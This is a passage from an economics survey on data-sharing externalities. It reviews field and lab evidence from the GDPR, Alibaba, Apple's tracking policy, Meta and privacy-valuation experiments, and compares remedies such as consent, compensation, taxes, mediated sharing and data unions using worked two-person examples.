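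### Whether predictions improved

The direct evidence on predictions is weaker than the evidence on cookies. Aridor and colleagues used the same accuracy measure as the shadow-profile study, in this case the probability that a randomly chosen buyer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-buyer. They estimate that this probability rose by 0.012, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.01 to a rise of about 0.03.

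Another measure, the mean squared error, rose significantly, probably because a larger share of searches led to a purchase rather than because predictions got worse. Suppose the algorithm gives everyone a 10% chance of buying. Its squared error is 0.81 for a buyer and 0.01 for a non-buyer. If buyers increase from 10% to 11% of searches, the average error rises from 0.090 to 0.098, even though buyers are no harder to tell apart from non-buyers. In the real data, the share of buyers rose by 0.9 percentage points and the error by 0.013. Measured separately for buyers and non-buyers, the error fell slightly, but not significantly.

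The company's algorithm was also slow to adjust, because it was trained on a moving window of past data that at first included the cookie deleters. Aridor and colleagues therefore estimated the long-run effect separately. They concluded that longer histories would probably improve predictions, while losing about a tenth of the data would do little harm. The second result is what one would expect from submodularity.

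### What the higher bids are worth

Clicks fell by 13.5% and bids rose by 12%, so revenue should have fallen by only about 3%. If the refusals caused the whole rise in bids, the spillover to the remaining clicks offset about three quarters of the value of the clicks that were lost. The revenue figures are too imprecise to confirm this, since they are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about 5%.

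Higher bids may also not benefit society. If advertisers had underestimated how many sales their clicks produced, they had been paying too little for those clicks, and paying more mostly moves money from advertisers to the company. Total surplus rises only if better information leads advertisers to reach people who benefit from seeing their offers.

Among people searching for flights who kept sharing their data, a larger proportion saw an advertisement after the law took effect. This might have saved them money, because the advertisements compare prices for the same trip. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the spillover on people who kept sharing is largely positive as long as firms use the data to show them relevant offers, but could become harmful if firms used it to set personalised prices. They did not measure what people paid for their trips, so they give no figure for either effect.

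### One consent request and the next

PYMNTS's *Contextual Consent* (2026) finds that the effects of a consent decision spread across a large service platform, because users see repeated requests through the same interface and each choice can affect the next. It combines records of users' choices over time with a randomised field experiment, both from that platform.

In this spillover, one request affects how the same user answers later ones, whereas in a data externality, one person's choice to share data affects other people. Suppose a platform offers both taxis and food delivery, and the taxi service asks for access to a user's contacts. If the request annoys her so much that she refuses all later ones, the delivery service loses her data too. If agreeing becomes a habit, the delivery service gains data that she might otherwise have withheld. A taxi service that considers only its own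 data would ask too often in the first case. In the second, it might ask too seldom from the delivery service's point of view, though the user might well disagree.

People's choices also depend on how the request is designed. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment that randomised cookie banners, found that users accepted all cookies more than half the time when the banner did not steer them. Putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted users towards options that were easier to reach, and many users dismissed the banner without choosing.

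Both studies make it harder to infer the private return to sharing from opt-in rates. If 60% of people agree to share, some may have agreed because of the previous request or the position of a button. The 12.5% fall in cookies in the GDPR study likewise reflects the banners the travel sites used.

### Average and marginal value

The *average value* of people's data is the firm's total gain from the data divided by the number of people who share. The *marginal value* is what the firm would lose if one of them withdrew. Whether one more person should share depends on the marginal value, which can be a tiny fraction of the average, as it was for the 1,000 people with identical tastes. A study that removes a lot of data at once can therefore badly overstate the marginal value.

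A person's data also have one marginal value for serving her and another for serving everyone else. Only the second is part of the spillover.

An experiment on Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform, mostly measured the first. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Tianshu Sun and colleagues (2023) stopped the home page's recommendation algorithm from using personal data for 555,800 randomly chosen customers. The algorithm then recommended a narrower set of products, and these customers clicked, browsed and bought much less than a control group. Purchases fell by 81%, according to Harvard Business Review (2024).

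Because Alibaba still had the data of all its other customers, the large fall suggests that other people's data are a poor substitute for a customer's own for recommending products. In Ichihashi's terms, the data are closer to complementary. A customer who refuses to share would then protect herself well from unwanted predictions but also lose most of the benefit of personalised recommendations.

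The 81% does not measure what customers lost. The change affected only recommendations on the home page, and customers could still search for products or shop elsewhere. Some may also have been better off without the impulse purchases they would have made.

The experiment points to a possible spillover through product variety. The fall was larger for niche merchants, while popular products and large sellers received more exposure. If many customers withdrew their data, some small merchants might leave the platform, and customers who still shared their data would lose access to those products. Sharing would then benefit others, so too few people might do it. But the experiment could not test this, because merchants still had all their other customers.

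### When iPhone users could refuse tracking

Apple's App Tracking Transparency, introduced in 2021, was a much larger shock to sellers. It requires iPhone apps to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had used such tracking to show advertisements to people likely to buy the advertised product.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) found that online sellers moved some of their advertising from Meta to Google, but those that had depended most on Meta still lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to less dependent sellers. Small firms bore most of the losses. In a working-paper version, they found that the share of people who clicked on the most affected kind of Meta advertisement fell by 37%.

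The estimates range widely, from 8% to 40%, because they depend on the method used. They also measure a relative loss. If a customer who no longer sees one shop's advertisement buys from another shop instead, the first shop's revenue falls by the value of the sale and the second's rises by the same amount. The gap between them widens by twice the value of the sale, although total sales have not changed.

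Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, come closer to measuring a marginal value. They studied offsite data, which record what Meta's users do on other companies' websites and apps. For more than 70,000 advertisers, they switched a small fraction of the traffic in live campaigns to data from Meta's own services. They also randomly prevented some users from seeing the advertisements, so they could count only the customers that a campaign had added.

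With offsite data, the median cost of each additional customer was $38.16. The median loss in effectiveness would raise this by 31%, to $49.93, and small advertisers would again lose the most. The experiment changed too little of the traffic to affect the rest of the market. If all advertisers lost the data at once, they would bid differently for advertising space, so the total loss could be larger or smaller than these figures imply.

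In both studies, ads can become less effective for two reasons: Meta knows less about the person seeing the ad, and it has fewer records of other people's purchases from which to learn what kind of person buys the product. Only the second is a spillover between people, and neither study separates the two. If most of the loss comes from the first, these large effects on sellers are weak evidence about whether too many or too few people share their data.

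### Leaving out one visit at a time

A firm can measure the spillover from one person's data to its predictions for everyone else by removing that data, rebuilding its algorithm and comparing the results. *Computing the Value of Data* (2019) tried something similar with two days of records from an online shop, covering about 1.1 million visits and 607,000 products. It left out one visit at a time and estimated how the shop's *conversion rate*, the share of visits that lead to a purchase, would change.

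Leaving out a visit changed the conversion rate by 0.289% on average, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. Some visits therefore had negative value, because the algorithm did better without them. This can't happen in the theoretical models, which assume that the firm knows exactly how to weigh every piece of data, but a real algorithm may treat one customer's odd purchase as a pattern.

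The sizes of these effects are harder to believe. *Computing the Value of Data* values one visit at 1.2% of the revenue from recommendations, or $1.2 million for a shop that earns $100 million from them. If a change of 0.289% were typical of all 1.1 million visits, the gains and losses would add up to more than 3,000 times the shop's revenue. Much of the change probably occurs because the algorithm is unstable and may give somewhat different recommendations after any small change to its data. A reliable estimate would require removing many different groups of visits and averaging the results.

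Even a reliable estimate would overstate the value of the data if it included purchases that people would have made without recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewing records to estimate how much a recommendation adds to people's own interest in a film or series. It then checks the model against an experiment that randomly changed recommendations and recorded what people watched instead. This separates the value of a recommendation from the value of the film or series itself, but does not show how much of the recommendation's value comes from other viewers' data.

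### What a money estimate still lacks

None of these studies estimates the whole gap between the private and social returns to sharing in money. The following table lists what each of the main ones observed:

| Study | Predictions about other people | Changes in what firms do | Gain or loss to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues, on the GDPR | Cookies return more often, but no clear change in accuracy | Higher bids, and a larger share of flight searchers see advertisements | Not measured |
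| Tianshu Sun and colleagues, on Alibaba | Not measured | Narrower recommendations for customers without personal data | Not measured |
| Aridor and colleagues, on Apple's policy | Not measured | Advertising moves from Meta to Google | Sellers' revenue only |
| Wernerfelt and colleagues, on Meta | Not measured | Held fixed for most traffic | Advertisers' costs only |
| *Computing the Value of Data* | Change in recommendations when one visit is left out | Not measured | The shop's estimated revenue only |

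Evidence is missing on how the number of people who share their data affects the prices and products offered to everyone else and, through them, everyone else's welfare. Ordinary experiments are badly suited to measuring these effects. Suppose a shop stops tracking a random half of its customers and then lowers its list price because it has fewer people to send discounts to. Both halves see the new price, so comparing them doesn't reveal the benefit to everyone who pays it.

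A better experiment would vary the share of people who opt in across separate markets, such as cities where a chain of shops can set different prices. Researchers could then compare what people who refuse to share pay in cities where few others share with what they pay in cities where many do. The experiment would need enough cities, because each one would count as a single observation.

Researchers still could not work out the effect on total surplus from prices alone. In Rui Sun's model of the insurer, the externality equals the change in *deadweight loss*, the surplus lost when a price stops someone from buying a product she values at more than it costs to provide. A shop's records include the sales it made but not the ones its price prevented, so researchers would have to estimate how much people who bought nothing would have been willing to pay. For the consumer standard, they would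 also have to count the extra money paid by people who bought anyway.

*Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2023) analyzes data-sharing externalities quantitatively, but it uses a theoretical model rather than field estimates. Its results therefore depend on assumptions about how firms use the data and how much this helps or harms people, neither of which the field studies measure.

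## Whether people take others into account when they share

In the 100-person example, each person would refuse to share if she also counted the 4.95 that the others lose when she shares. People give some weight to others in laboratory public-goods games, and recent experiments test whether they also do so when they sell personal data.

### The price of exposing someone else

*Keep them out of It!* (Friehe, Gerhards and Weber, 2025) reports a large online experiment in which participants stated how much money they would accept for their personal data. In the benchmark treatment, a sale affected only the seller. In two other treatments, it also had a 50% or 100% chance of compromising a peer's data, which would expose the peer to personalised prices.

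Participants were less willing to sell data when the sale put a peer at risk. On average, they wanted about €0.60 more if the sale would cost the peer an expected €2, according to King's Business School's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025). This means they took account of about 30% of the harm.

They did not ask for more when the harm was certain than when it had a 50% chance. Someone who weighed the peer's expected loss would have wanted twice as much. The researchers suggest that people were following a moral rule instead of comparing costs and benefits. If the €0.60 is a fixed charge for harming someone, a person who gains €1 by sharing would share even if it cost her peer €2, and a person who gains €0.50 would refuse even if sharing cost her peer only €0.20. Both decisions leave the pair worse off than the alternative.

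Franziska Weber, one of the experimenters, argues in the lecture *To Share or Not to Share Others' Data* that such results are evidence against the claim that people are oblivious to the externality. But the experiment told participants about the harm, and ordinary consent screens rarely do. Weber notes that the GDPR is built around the individual and largely neglects other people when someone consents. The models may therefore roughly describe what people do when they click "I agree", even if they are wrong about what people care about.

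### Whether this much concern is enough

Suppose everyone in the 100-person example gives others' losses a weight of 30%. Each person then counts 1.49 of the 4.95 in losses to others, which is less than her private gain of 2, so everyone still shares. The weight would have to exceed 40% for anyone to refuse. Concern for others at the measured level would prevent harmful sharing only where the private gain is smaller.

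When data are correlated, even complete concern for others may not be enough to prevent inefficient sharing. Take Ann and Ben again, with a *v* of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8. If Ben sells, his own data already leak 0.5 about him, and Ann's data raise this to 0.595, so her sale causes him a loss of only 0.143. In the table, the price Ann wants includes a share of that loss, and Ben's price is calculated the same way.

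| Weight on the other's loss | Price each accepts if the other sells | Platform's profit | Each person's result, leaving out concern for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.413 | 0.365 | −0.48 |
| 30% | 0.456 | 0.279 | −0.44 |
| 100% | 0.556 | 0.079 | −0.34 |

The platform buys both people's data in every row, although they would be better off if neither sold. Each correctly reasons that her own refusal would do little to help the other. In the group of 100 people with identical tastes, someone who cared about the other 99 as much as about herself would still sell for about 0.015, because the platform would learn almost as much without her. These results assume that each person expects the others to sell.

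People who follow a rule against exposing others may do better here than people who calculate the expected harm. Suppose Ann and Ben each feel responsible for the full 0.48 loss that their data would cause the other if the other refused to sell. Each would then want 0.893 to sell, and the platform could not afford to buy from both. Ignoring probability, as the participants did, is a mistake in a two-person problem, but in a large group such a rule can prevent a loss that no single person could prevent.

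### What others do and what one ought to do

Friehe and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce sharing. Telling participants what a peer had decided influenced 27% of them and, on average, made people more willing to sell. Asking them to reflect on social norms reduced their willingness to sell by 10% to 12.5%.

Ackfeld and Güth (2023), in *Personal information disclosure under competition for benefits*, likewise found that comparison with peers increased disclosure beyond the effect of incentives alone. The increase came from people who had disclosed less at first, and they reported feeling more compelled to reveal information. In a real market, people who learned that others had shared would also have a selfish reason to share, since they would have less privacy left to protect.

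This complicates a remedy that King's Business School mentions, a message such as "Most users prefer not to share this kind of data". A website could honestly display that message only where it was true. In the cookie-banner experiment described earlier, users accepted all cookies more than half the time when the design did not steer them, so an honest message there would probably have encouraged acceptance. Asking people what one ought to do avoids this problem, but a reduction of 10% to 12.5% is modest, and people who see the same question on every website may stop thinking about it.

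People may also think it fair to expose others who would do the same to them. Weber (2026), in *Experimental insights on consumer data sharing behaviour*, raises this possibility for data that people share directly about others, such as a contact list, and leaves open in which contexts it holds. If Ann and Ben each feel entitled to sell because the other does, concern for others will be weakest where sharing is already common.

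### Objecting to the buyer's profit

People also become less willing to share when they learn that a buyer will profit from reselling their data. In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, Wu (2025) had 1,188 people answer a 50-item personality questionnaire and then decide whether to sell their scores, with their names and email addresses, to other people registered for the study. Each participant saw a list of five prices between $0.01 and $2.99 and marked the ones she would accept. A random draw set the actual price, so nobody could gain by overstating her minimum price.

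Every participant faced four sets of conditions in random order, and the experimenter carried out one of her choices for real.

| What participants knew about the recipients | Refused every price | Extra amount wanted by those willing to sell |
|---|---|---|
| One recipient | 21% | – |
| 30 recipients | 29% | $0.10 |
| One recipient, who could profit from the data | 37% | $0.25 |
| One recipient, who could profit by selling to a third party | About 40% | $0.39 |

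Resale also lets one more person see the data, but that cannot explain much of the effect of resale, because participants were more reluctant to sell to one participant who would resell to another than to 30 who would not. When all 30 recipients could resell, participants were about as reluctant as with a single reseller.

The effect was weaker in each participant's first choice, when they had nothing to compare it with. Mentioning resale multiplied the odds of refusing by 2.8 across all choices, but by only about 1.6 in first choices, where the prices of those willing to sell did not differ measurably. People usually see only one version of a real consent request, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide. Most participants were students, and Wu cautions that people may expect different things from a research study than from a company.

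This objection to resale does not reflect concern for other consumers, since the resale in the experiment brought the recipient a profit and cost no other participant anything. Wu suggests that people may want a fair share of the profit, feel that the data still belong to them, or think it wrong for others to trade in them. None of these objections depends on the size of the data externality. A person might refuse to let a company sell her medical records, which would help other patients, yet let a shop track her because it keeps the data and uses them only to set its list price.

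Other experiments have had less consistent results. In *Paying with your personal data* (Rockenbach, Sadrieh and Schielke, 2021), people could contribute to a public good that also earned a large profit for a "big player" who contributed nothing. People gave fewer neutral tokens when the big player was present, but no less personal information. Unlike in Wu's experiment, contributing also benefited the contributors themselves. In *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets*, more than 40% of participants refused to put any price on personal data, and sharing the profit with the people the data described did not make participants more willing to set one. This suggests that some participants objected to the trade itself, and that payment would not remove their objection.

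### What a low price proves

People say they care about privacy and then give data away for very little, a pattern known as the *privacy paradox*. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card.

Correlated data offer one explanation, as when Ben's sale made Ann's *v* of 1.5 look like 0.69. Her price correctly measures what she loses by selling, given that Ben sells, but not what she would pay for the platform to know nothing about her. A regulator needs the second figure to judge the whole market.

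This explanation fits a sale to a large platform better than most experiments. Wu's recipients could not have learned a participant's name and exact personality scores from anyone else's answers. The explanation also requires people to have some idea of how much a firm can learn without their data. If Ann wrongly believed that refusing would keep her taste secret, she would ask too much for her data, not too little.

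Correlation between people's data also cannot explain why people demand so much more money to give up privacy than they would pay to keep it. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, both amounts equal the loss a person suffers from what their own data add to what others' data already reveal. In an experiment that Cofone reviews, people demanded more than five times as much to let their information become public as they would pay to prevent it. For other goods, the ratio is usually about three.

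### Real indifference

Some people may not mind sharing personal data. Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010), in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, set up two competing online shops that required different personal data. Customers tended to buy from the cheaper shop even if it asked for more sensitive information. When prices were equal, they showed no preference. Shopping at the more private shop took no longer and delivery was just as fast, so inconvenience cannot explain the result. But the experimenters deliberately did not draw attention to privacy, so the experiment cannot show whether customers did not care about the difference or did not notice it.

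Studies that make the sale of data obvious find higher prices. In Benndorf and Normann's *The willingness to sell personal data*, participants knew that the data were for marketing, and 10% to 20% refused to sell. The rest wanted about €15 for their contact details and €19 for details from Facebook.

Averages also hide large differences between people. Lin (2021) separates the value people place on privacy for its own sake from the money they expect to lose when a firm uses their data. The first value averaged only between $0.14 and $2.37 for each demographic fact, but for some people it exceeded what the data were worth to the firm. In the models, these people suffer the worst losses when they resemble others who sell their data cheaply, so a market can be harmful even when the average price is low.

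### Defaults, price lists and looking away

The same person may also want very different amounts for their data depending on how a firm asks. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much they would accept for several kinds of data. Some saw prices from $0 to $50 and others from $50 to $100. The lower price range reduced valuations by 37% to 53%. Making sharing the default reduced them by 14% to 22% compared with an opt-in default.

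The effect of the price list is about as large as the gap between Ann's apparent *v* of 0.69 and her true 1.5, so we can't tell from a single low price whether other people's data or the wording of the offer caused it. The lower list also increased the proportion of people with extremely high valuations from 15.5% to 21.2%. Many of these people would not sell at any price.

Participants put the highest price on their lists of friends and followers, at a median almost $9 above the price of their posts. This might reflect concern for their friends, but a person's contacts also reveal a lot about her, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

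Those who asked for less were on average younger, poorer and less educated, and people with these characteristics also tended to respond more strongly to the framing. A firm that designs its requests to collect as much data as possible may therefore collect too much from these groups in particular. If their data are most predictive of people like them, the spillover will also fall mainly on members of these groups who refused to share. Kumar, Miller and Milne (2026), in *Navigating a Changing Privacy Landscape*, find that people also share differently depending on whether a company asks them to provide, keep or delete information.

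Some people avoid finding out what they are giving up. Svirsky (2022), in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, offered participants a choice between more privacy and an extra 50 cents. In one treatment they saw both, while in the other they saw the two amounts of money but had to click to learn which option was more private. People willing to pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy when they saw the trade-off gave their data away for a small bonus when they could avoid looking. They did not do this when the hidden information was a second sum of money, so the effort of clicking does not explain the result.

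In an earlier version of this work, Svirsky (2018), the experiment ran several weeks before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, at the peak of the news, and a month later. People's preferences for privacy did not change, but they avoided the information less. The scandal seems to have made privacy harder to ignore. If people also avoid learning about harm to others, a link to an explanation of the spillover would be less effective than a statement that everyone has to see.

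### Uncertainty about the risk

Cofone argues that people disclose data because they do not know what firms will do with it. The usual alternative explanation is temptation, where people take an immediate reward they know they will regret. Someone who fears temptation should value a way to commit in advance, while someone unsure of the risk should value the freedom to change her mind. In Cofone's online field experiment, which put prices on both, participants favoured the freedom to change their minds.

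This is evidence against temptation, but it does not rule out an effect from correlated data. A person may want to reconsider because she does not yet know how many others will share. Flexibility may also be worth less than she thinks. If Ann deletes her data after both she and Ben have sold, the platform's information about her falls only from 0.595 to 0.32.

Other evidence also suggests that people are unsure what their data are worth. *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data* (Collis, Moehring and colleagues, 2022) measured how much people wanted for their social media data before and after they received information about it. Wu reports that people revised their valuations once they learned the data's market value. If they had already known how much selling their data would hurt them, the market value should not have changed the lowest price they would accept.

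### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would vary what the buyer already knows. Researchers could collect data from a large group and use it to predict some fact about each new participant. They would then tell her how accurate the prediction was and ask what she would accept for her own data. Someone like Ann would ask for much less when the buyer could already predict her well than when it knew nothing about her, while someone with no interest in privacy would ask for almost nothing in both cases.

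The researchers could randomise the other features of the offer independently:

| Explanation | Change to the offer | Expected response if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's data | The buyer can already predict her more accurately | She accepts less |
| Real indifference | Any of the changes in this table | Her price stays close to zero |
| Framing | A different default or list of prices | Her price changes although the sale is the same |
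| Information avoidance | The consequences appear without a click | She wants more |
| Uncertainty about risk | She can withdraw her data later | She accepts less |
| Concern for others | The sale also exposes a peer | She wants more |

Several explanations could be true at once, and this design would let researchers compare the sizes of their effects. It could also show whether concern for a peer shrinks when the buyer already knows a lot about that peer, as the calculation for Ann and Ben assumes, or stays the same however much the buyer knows. Each participant should make only one choice, because Wu's results suggest that people respond more strongly when they can compare offers. The experiment would therefore need many more participants than one where everyone answers every version.

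## Remedies and how they perform in the models

### Consent and compensation

Consent gives a person control only over her own record. If the correlation between Ann and Ben is 0.8 and Ann refuses to share, the platform still learns 0.32 about her from the data Ben shares.

Data protection law covers some inferences. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which can include a prediction that a firm attaches to Ann's name. California's Consumer Privacy Act lists inferences that a firm uses to build a consumer's profile. Ann can ask to see such predictions, and under the GDPR she can object to their use in direct marketing. But she has no say in whether Ben shares his data, and the GDPR allows firms to process some personal data without consent. A general pattern, such as a link between buying dark chocolate and liking strong coffee,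 is not about an identifiable person, so a firm can learn it from people who agreed to share their data and apply it to people who did not.

Another remedy is to make the platform compensate everyone it learns about, whether or not they sold their data. Each person would receive *v* times the information leaked about her. The platform's profit would then equal the total surplus, which is the sum of (1 − *v*) times each person's leaked information, so it would buy data only when the purchase was good for society. If Ann and Ben both have a *v* of 1.5, the platform would owe them a total of 1.786 for information worth 1.190 to it, so it would buy nothing.

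This requires the platform to know each person's *v*, and people have a reason to exaggerate it. According to *A Survey on Data Pricing* (2020), some proposed data markets compensate a seller when a buyer uses another seller's correlated data. But the survey also reports Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth's finding that, in general, no mechanism can compensate people properly if nobody knows beforehand how their private data relate to their privacy costs. For example, if people with a stigmatised illness ask for more money, a high payment reveals the illness.

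### Competition between platforms

Acemoglu and colleagues use a model with two platforms to test whether competition helps by raising the price of data. Both platforms announce the prices they will pay each user, and then all users decide at the same time which platform to join and whether to share their data. Each platform also offers a service that improves as more people join it and is valuable enough that everyone joins one of the two. Each platform learns only from its own users.

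Suppose Ann and Ben both have a *v* of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, so total surplus is highest if both share with the same platform. If they do, each loses 0.536 in privacy. If they share with different platforms, each loses only 0.45, because neither platform can use one person's data to predict the other. So when both platforms pay the same price, Ann and Ben prefer different platforms unless being on the same one is worth at least 0.086 to each of them.

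Separating saves the two people 0.171 in privacy losses, but the platforms lose information worth 0.190. If each person valued being together at 0.05, total surplus falls by 0.119. A monopoly would have been efficient here, since both people have a *v* below 1. Acemoglu and colleagues show that competition can create this inefficiency even when nobody with a *v* above 1 is correlated with anyone else.

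Putting Ann and Ben on separate platforms could help when *v* is 1.5. A monopoly platform buys data from both, at a loss to society of 0.595. On separate platforms, each would want 0.75 for data worth 0.5 to the platform, so neither would sell.

The result also depends on how much people gain from being on the same platform. If the gain is very large, a rival cannot attract a few users at a time, but it might attract all of them at once. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this threat can sustain the social optimum even when the data of people who value privacy highly are correlated with the data of people who value it less, although inefficient equilibria also exist. If the gain is smaller, a rival can lure away some of the people who value privacy less and buy their data, so the optimum is no longer sustained. The findings are similar if users choose a platform before they see the prices.

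Separation protects people only if the platforms keep their data apart. If both sell to the same data broker, or one platform can track the other's users around the web, Ann gains little by avoiding the platform that Ben uses. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, competition between the sellers who use the data can make consumers better or worse off.

### Taxes on data sales

A tax can make harmful data sales unprofitable. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, an authority could set a prohibitive tax on the data of people who should not share and leave everyone else's data untaxed. This always achieves the social optimum, because the platform still buys from everyone who is untaxed.

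In the earlier example where Ann has a *v* of 0.5 and Ben has a *v* of 1.5, the platform buys data from both, although only Ann should sell. Adding Ben's data raises the platform's profit from 0.57 to 0.64, so any tax above 0.07 on his sale stops the platform from buying it.

A uniform tax applies the same charge to every sale. The table shows how it affects total surplus, including tax revenue, for three separate pairs of people. Ann's *v* is 0.5 in each pair, and Ben's varies.

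| Tax per sale | Ben's *v* is 1.1 | Ben's *v* is 1.5 | Ben's *v* is 3 | All three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0 | −0.39 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.39 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.39 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate tax for each person | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |

A tax of 0.1 stops only the harmful sale in the middle pair. A tax of 0.3 also stops a useful sale in the first pair. Stopping Ann's sale in the last pair requires a tax above 0.57, which closes the whole market. Closing it is the best a uniform tax can do for these three pairs, but it gives up the 0.33 that separate taxes would achieve. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a high uniform tax always helps when the market's total surplus is negative, but may not otherwise.

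To set a separate tax for each person, the authority would have to know exactly how people's data are correlated and how much each person values privacy. It would therefore have to collect a lot of personal information to protect people's privacy, and people would have reason to mislead it. For example, Ben loses from Ann's sale whether or not he sells his own data, so he would overstate his *v* to get her sale taxed.

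### A mediator that removes correlations

Acemoglu and colleagues also propose *mediated sharing*, in which a trusted third party alters people's data before a platform sees them. The aim is to let Ann sell information about herself without revealing anything about Ben. With two people, it works like this:

1. Ann and Ben both send their data to the mediator, even if they do not want to sell.
2. The mediator subtracts *r* times Ben's data from Ann's, which gives S₁ − rS₂. It does the same for Ben, which gives S₂ − rS₁.
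3. It passes on only the altered data of people who agree to sell.

(The published formula also divides by 1 − r², which does not change how much the data reveal.)

Ann's original data have covariance *r* with Ben's type, and so does the part the mediator subtracts. The difference therefore has zero covariance with Ben's type, so the platform learns nothing about Ben if only Ann sells.

It also learns much less about Ann. Her altered data have a covariance of 1 − r² with her type and a variance of 2, so the leaked information about her is (1 − r²)²/2. At a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.065 instead of 0.5, because most of what made her data useful was the part of her taste that she shares with Ben. Only 0.36 of the variance in her taste is unrelated to Ben's, so even a perfect measure of that part would leak only 0.36 about her.

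If both people sell, the platform can combine the two altered records to recover the originals, so it still learns 0.595 about each person. But it has to pay more, because it now learns nothing about someone who refuses. If Ann and Ben both have a *v* of 1.5, each wants 0.893 instead of 0.413, and the harmful sale no longer takes place.

| Ann's *v* | Ben's *v* | Highest total surplus without a mediator | Market without a mediator | Market with a mediator |
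|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

In the third row, mediation does better than any pattern of ordinary sharing, because Ann can sell a little information without harming Ben. In the last row, it does worse than the market, because Ann cares very little about privacy and the platform gains more from her original data than Ben loses.

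The last row contradicts Acemoglu and colleagues' conclusion that mediation never lowers total surplus. They base it on the claim that mediation leaves the information leaked about people who sell unchanged. In the two-person calculation, that is true if everyone sells, but not if Ann sells and Ben refuses. Their other conclusion, that total surplus is never negative with a mediator, still holds.

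The case for mediation is stronger by the consumer standard, because nobody can lose from other people's sales and all sellers are fully compensated. In the last row, mediation removes Ben's loss of 0.64 and reduces the platform's profit by 0.71.

The mediator needs to know the correlations but not anyone's *v*, since each person can decide for herself. Small errors in the correlations cause only limited leakage. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the mediator uses 0.6, Ann's sale leaks about 0.02 about Ben, compared with 0.32 without the mediator.

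The bigger difficulty is that Ben has to trust the mediator. He must give it his data to keep the data from the platform, and if the mediator leaked or sold the data, he would be worse off than if he had never taken part. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a more practical version that removes correlations between groups of people instead of between individuals.

### When a platform controls what sellers learn

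Mediation would not help when people affect one another but their data are uncorrelated. In *Competitive Markets for Personal Data*, Galperti and colleagues trace a market failure to the platform's control over what sellers learn about its users. In the pooling example described earlier, low-value consumers help high-value ones get a lower price but receive no reward.

Nobody shares data when there are 100 low-value and 200 high-value consumers and each would give up an outside benefit of 0.5 by sharing. Yet if 100 pairs of one low-value and one high-value consumer shared, the total payoff of consumers and the platform would rise by 40, and the platform would gain 0.4 from each pair. Galperti and colleagues offer three solutions.

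A **data union** collects everyone's data, decides which records to sell and divides the proceeds. Here it would sell 100 records of each kind and charge the platform its full gain of 40. That is not enough to pay each low-value consumer the 0.5 she gives up, so the union also charges each high-value consumer at least 0.05. High-value consumers accept because each has a one-in-two chance of getting a low price, which is worth 1 to her.

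The union works because members cannot choose whether it sells their records, and because members whose records it does not sell keep their outside benefit. It would be efficient even if it did not act in its members' interests. Galperti and colleagues show that a union run for the platform's profit would sell the same records but leave consumers with no more than their outside benefits.

**Taxes and subsidies.** A government could pay 0.1 to each low-value consumer who shares and charge 0.5 to each high-value consumer who shares. The platform pays 0.4 for a low-value consumer's record, so the subsidy raises the total to 0.5, which is what the consumer gives up by sharing. The tax leaves high-value consumers indifferent between sharing and refusing, so 100 of them can share. The government has 40 left, which it can return to consumers. If the outside benefit were only 0.1, too many high-value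 consumers would share, and a tax of 0.9 on each would correct this.

These taxes depend on the kind of record rather than the person, so they need less information than the personal taxes above, but the government must still be able to tell the kinds apart. In the model, each record proves what its owner would pay, but in practice high-value consumers would try to look like low-value ones to collect the subsidy.

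**Prices that depend on use.** The market could set a separate price for each way the platform might use a record. When a record is used to get the low price, a low-value consumer would receive 0.9 and a high-value consumer would pay 0.5. The platform would pay a net 0.4 for each pair, which equals its gain. It could not collect 0.5 from unlimited high-value consumers, because it would have to get each of them the low price, and the seller agrees to that price only if the group contains enough low-value consumers.

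All three solutions create the same 40 but divide it differently:

| | Low-value consumer gets | High-value consumer gets, on average | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Data union that divides the gain equally | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Taxes and subsidies, before any refund | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40 |
| Prices that depend on use | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

Use-based prices can also correct a platform's poor use of data, which the other two solutions take as given. Galperti and colleagues compare these prices to the GDPR's requirement that a firm specify its purposes when it collects data. But specifying a purpose is much simpler than running a market for every purpose, and each market would need many buyers and sellers to be competitive.

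A data union could also help with correlated data, because it would account for the harm to Ben from selling Ann's data. However, it has little power if many people stay outside it. In the earlier example of 100 people with identical tastes and a *v* of 1.5, if 90 join a union that refuses to sell, the platform can still buy the other ten people's data for about 0.14 in total. It then learns 0.91 about everyone, compared with 0.99 if all 100 had sold.

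### A veto over the use of other people's data

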